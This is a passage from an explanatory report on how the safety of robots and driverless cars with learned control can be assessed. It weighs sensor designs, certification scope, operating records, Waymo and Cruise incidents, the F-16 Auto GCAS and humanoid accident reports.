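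Even a good detector may miss people too often. Suppose workers enter the loading area five times an hour during muting and the network misses one entry in 10,000. The forklift then works near an undetected person about once every 2,000 hours. That is 500 times the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed at PL d, the usual level for person detection on driverless trucks. The comparison is rough, and a missed worker will not always be in the forklift's path. But to match the PL d limit, the network could miss only one entry in five million, and testers would need 15 million entries without a miss to be 95% confident that it met that limit.

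Designers could reduce the risk by muting only the sensors that face the trailer walls and cargo. Anyone who enters after the forklift has to come from the open end, so a rear scanner that stayed on could detect a person the cameras had missed.

NVIDIA claims the system provides more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors alone, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible when the cameras only add stops, such as when a worker is about to come round a corner. It is less convincing for muting, because a learned detector then removes a restriction that a simpler sensor would have enforced.

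### Ultrasonic sensors and robot skin

Some newer sensors can detect people without recognising them. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) describes one from the Norwegian company Sonair. An ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse of sound and times the echo, which arrives about 12 milliseconds later if the object is two metres away. The echo reaches several microphones at slightly different times, and the sensor uses these differences to work out its direction.

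A three-dimensional sensor can detect a hand that a laser scanner misses. Testers can measure its performance against a specification, such as detecting an object of a certain size at a certain distance, without collecting pictures of every kind of person. An ultrasonic sensor can also detect glass doors, which cameras can miss, because sound reflects off them. But it detects boxes too, so on its own it would stop Digit in front of a shelf.

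One way around this is to treat every nearby object as a possible person and approach it slowly. In the demonstration that Automation World describes, Digit moved 66 plastic bins an hour, or one every 55 seconds. If slow approaches added ten seconds per bin, the rate would fall by 15%, to about 56 an hour. Some customers might accept that to get a safety function without a neural network. The robot would also have to approach slowly enough to stop before it hurt someone, and it could still fall on them.

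The Italian company Generative Bionics is developing a humanoid, Gene.01, that combines independent safety-critical control with a skin that senses force, proximity, pressure, contact and temperature, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The skin can detect someone pressed against the robot's back, where a camera may not see. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, so the design has no record in industrial use yet.

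Contact sensing can shorten a collision but can't prevent the initial impact. The arm in the separation example moves at one metre per second and travels 0.3 metres between detection and standstill. It could stop before touching a stationary person only if its skin detected them from at least 0.3 metres away. The description of Gene.01 includes no proximity-sensing range.

Universal Robots' documentation is more useful for checking a design than Agility's accounts, which mostly name components. It lists the quantities its arms limit and explains what happens when an arm exceeds a limit. A customer planning to remove a fence would also need to know Digit 5's maximum stopping time and distance, the conditions under which it detects people, and the heaviest load with which it can stop safely.

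### What an inspection certifies

Companies use words such as "certified", "inspected" and "approved" for assessments of very different scope.

| Assessment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of a sensor or safety PLC | The component meets its specification | Whether the component suits the robot and the designer has set it up correctly |
| TÜV Rheinland's inspection of the trailer-loading example | A safety concept | The finished system's performance in a real warehouse |
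| Inspection by NVIDIA's lab | The product integrates Halos correctly and meets AI safety and cybersecurity requirements | Final certification of the product |
| Field evaluation at a customer's site | The equipment installed there | Other sites and later versions |
| Certification of the whole robot | The robot within its stated uses and limits | The customer's layout, tools and workpieces |

NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable", which means designers can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if they meet its conditions of use. The rating does not cover the neural network that supplies the island's information. If the island fails dangerously once in 100 million hours and the network misses a person once in 2,000, nearly all the risk comes from the network.

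NVIDIA's inspection lab assesses products built on NVIDIA's own platform. The lab is an accredited inspection body, and NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and other certifiers recognise its work as part of their process. A robot maker can then avoid repeating the assessment of the computer and system software. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, and if certifiers accept the lab's findings without checking them, one mistake could affect many different robots.

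An earlier version of Digit passed a field evaluation at a customer's site. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says that a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) checked the robot for mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards. Agility concludes that Digit is now "regulatory-approved", which overstates the result because OSHA did not approve Digit. OSHA explains that its recognition applies to the laboratory, for particular products and test standards. For example, *OSHA Expands UL LLC's NRTL Recognition to Include New Robotics Safety Standard* describes how the agency added UL 3300 to UL's scope.

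Agility acknowledges that these evaluations are site-specific. Every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers, so the evaluations and the 65,000 operating hours that Agility reports are weak evidence that Digit 5 will be safe without barriers.

The certifier of Digit 5 will have to assess how reliably the robot detects people, how far it moves before stopping, and whether it can reach a stable posture from every stage of its work. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, is still a draft, so the certifier will have to assemble its criteria from other standards. Buyers will need to check what the certificate covers, because a certificate for the safety controller alone would not cover the person detector or the software that makes the robot squat.

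## Incidents and operating records

Whoever certifies Digit 5 will want to know how earlier robots behaved in real use. Driverless cars have the largest record of any machines with learned control, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and American regulators require crash reports. Humanoids have a much shorter record.

### How much a clean record proves

If a robot or an AI safety function runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that it meets even the weak end of PL d, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, therefore takes about three million hours without such a failure.

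Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, but gives no count of dangerous failures. The table shows what that many hours would prove for different numbers of dangerous failures.

| Dangerous failures | Upper limit from 65,000 hours | Hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 4.7 million |
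| 2 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 6.3 million |

Even in the best case, Digit only falls in the range for PL a. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, although Agility has changed Digit's safety system several times.

Digit works behind barriers, which makes its operating record even weaker evidence of safety around people. Hours with no one nearby can't show whether a detector misses people, and a protective stop that is never triggered can be broken without anyone noticing. If people are within reach of a robot 5% of the time, three million hours near people would take 60 million operating hours, or about eight years for a fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day.

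### Waymo's crashes on city streets

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
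| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. For crashes with serious injuries, the counts are about 3 and 57. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in serious-injury crashes, because even the 95% upper limit for a count of three, 7.75, is 86% below 57. Waymo considers its mileage still too small to compare deaths alone.

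A biased benchmark could also exaggerate the difference. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The airbag comparison largely avoids this problem because airbags deploy whether or not the robotaxi has passengers.

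Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had. If the researchers had judged 50% more crashes to be reportable, the reduction would still have been 52%. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

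Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars. Some people worry that cautious robots brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, but caution does not seem to have made this problem worse overall, even though front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's total mileage is equivalent to about 18 million hours of driving, with one injury crash per 100,000 hours and one serious crash per six million. The serious-crash rate falls within the PL d range, but a Performance Level concerns failures of a safety function, while Waymo's crash counts include crashes that other drivers caused and leave out failures that hurt nobody.

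The record also covers the whole car, so it can't be used to separate the contribution of the driving policy from that of emergency braking or the remote staff who advise the cars. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo pools all its versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but a good average could hide an update that made the cars less safe.

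### Closed lanes on freeways

Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, and a different kind of failure soon emerged on those rides.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. After these incidents, Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

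On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrective measures. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions.

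The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes. Either the car failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, which is a policy failure. A collision filter would not reliably have helped, because the hazard is that the lane is closed, and a closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres before the first worker.

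A simpler limit could have covered the planned closures. Road authorities knew about them in advance, so a map could have barred the cars from those lanes without relying on them to recognise cones, provided the information was accurate and reached the fleet in time. The DMV imposed a much cruder version of this limit, which also doesn't depend on recognising construction zones but removes the freeway service.

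None of these events appears in the injury statistics. A car can repeatedly enter closed lanes without changing its crash rate, as long as nobody is in them. The incident counts also don't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they handled correctly.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

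Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman before the impact. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its planned response was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car also miscalculated its position and did not detect that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. One of its cameras had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

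After perception failed, the car's fallback manoeuvre caused the dragging injury. Stopping at the roadside is a common minimal risk condition, but the manoeuvre to get there is safe only if nobody is under the car. Cruise's software relied on a single, incorrect classification to choose between pulling over and staying stopped.

A more cautious design would make staying still the default after any collision. Before the impact, the car had detected a person just ahead. If it then lost track of her, that alone could have been a reason not to move, even if it didn't recognise her legs. Similarly, machinery standards forbid automatic restart after an emergency stop because someone may still be in the danger zone.

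Remote staff were unlikely to correct the mistake in time. The dragging lasted about 3.5 seconds if the car accelerated evenly from a standstill to the 7.7 miles per hour that Fox Business reports. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw.

People also failed after the crash. Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had dragged her. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* summarises a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video in meetings. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the video. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. Smith (2024),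 a legal scholar, points out that Cruise and its owner, GM, are both clients of Quinn Emanuel, and that the report covers almost none of the dealings between the two companies.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledges that the DMV did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. If regulators had relied on the first account, they would have recorded that the car braked after an unavoidable impact, and the faulty fallback could have stayed in service.

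### Many cars stopping at once

Stopping can also cause harm, especially when a whole fleet does it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up.

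A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. The requests keep three or four people busy on average, so a team of ten has plenty of spare time. If a power cut makes 500 cars request help at once, the same team needs 100 minutes to answer them all.

The fallback failed here because it depended on remote staff, and there were suddenly too few of them. Fleet operators have to consider common causes of failure across thousands of machines, just as engineers who calculate a Performance Level have to consider them across two channels in one machine. A car could depend less on remote staff by first moving out of the junction, but the Cruise crash shows why it must check that moving is safe.

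The same problem could occur in a warehouse where 150 humanoids share a wireless network or a set of building cameras. If the shared system failed, all the robots might stop together. This would mostly cause delays, but it could be dangerous if some of them stopped in front of an emergency exit or sat down in the path of a forklift.

### F-16s saved by an automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter resembles a Simplex backup, except that the untrusted controller is the pilot. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, it runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

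The US Air Force began fitting aircraft with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably differ because the two organisations last updated them at different times.

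Calling an event a save requires estimating what would otherwise have happened, and some of these estimates are more convincing than others. Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight test base, describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration before the system pulled the aircraft up. An unconscious pilot would have been very unlikely to recover in time. The case for a save would be weaker if a conscious pilot had already been starting to pull up.

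The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if the system had worked in all of 12 emergencies, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Counts of saves also leave out emergencies in which the system failed and unnecessary pull-ups during normal flight.

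Accident rates before and after installation would be better evidence. For part of the earlier period, DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 accidents with 24 deaths from 1992 to 2004, or about 2.6 accidents a year. A fair comparison would also need the later accidents, flight hours and the share of aircraft with the system. The timing of installation matters because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, when installation had only just begun.

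Despite these gaps, Auto GCAS is the best operating evidence in this area that an automatic backup can save lives when the main controller fails. But it works in unusually favourable conditions. The ground does not move, maps give its height, and an aircraft normally has room to pull up. A kitchen robot has to avoid moving people, and it may have only centimetres to spare.

### Accidents with robots

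Official records count injuries involving robots but not the hours people spend near the machines. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched federal records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Most of the robots were stationary, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. In those maintenance accidents, the safety layer that failed was probably people and procedures, for example when someone worked inside the fence without isolating the power.

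That is fewer than two deaths a year, but without data on hours of exposure, nobody can calculate the risk per hour. Industrial robots of that period mostly ran fixed programs, so the deaths are also of little use in judging learned policies.

Public evidence about humanoid accidents consists mainly of allegations and videos. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 for wrongful termination. Gruendel says he had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Futurism, the lawsuit describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door.

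Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The allegations and the reply are the parties' claims, not an investigator's findings. A court could decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without establishing why the robot struck the refrigerator.

If the account of the punch is accurate, the limits failed or were missing. A policy error or a software bug could have started the movement, but independent limits on speed and force should have made it too weak to gash a steel door. Prototypes may lack such limits during development, which leaves distance as the remaining protection, and the employee was too close. An investigator would need the robot's logs, configured limits and measured arm speed to tell these explanations apart.

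Two widely shared videos from 2025 show incidents with the H1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. In one, the robot lurched towards spectators at a festival before staff pulled it back. In the other, an H1 hanging from a small crane began to thrash its arms and legs near two workers. A balance policy might react this way when the robot's feet touch nothing, since that input may be unlike its training data, but the video cannot confirm this. Which layer failed is unknown in both cases.

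Demonstration videos have the opposite bias, because companies choose which ones to publish. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) points out that a polished demonstration only shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions. According to the article, humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in the data systems needed to learn from failures. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues in the article that a robot maker earns trust by showing that it keeps learning from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that argument, but humanoid makers and driverless car companies do differ in their public records.

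### Missing miles and unreported failures

Even for cars, most companies publish too little to calculate a crash rate. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes with Waymo's automation engaged, 50 with Cruise's and 10 with Zoox's. These counts do not show which company was safest, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. If all 50 Cruise crashes had happened without a driver, Cruise would have needed 39 million driverless miles to match Waymo's driverless crash rate.

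Unreported failures can distort an estimated failure rate as much as missing mileage can. Three undisclosed dangerous failures in Digit's 65,000 hours would raise the upper limit on its dangerous failure rate from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. There is no sign that Agility has withheld any, but outsiders cannot check.

California has started to close some of these gaps. Sierra Daily News reports that its 2026 rules for driverless vehicles require data on miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The record should therefore include cars that block a junction during a power cut, even if nobody crashes. It may still omit a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane, unless the company recognises the mistake and reports it as a system failure.

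American employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries to OSHA, but they don't have to report humanoid robots' operating hours or near misses. If a humanoid hit a refrigerator beside a worker every week but injured no one, those malfunctions would not appear in OSHA's injury reports.
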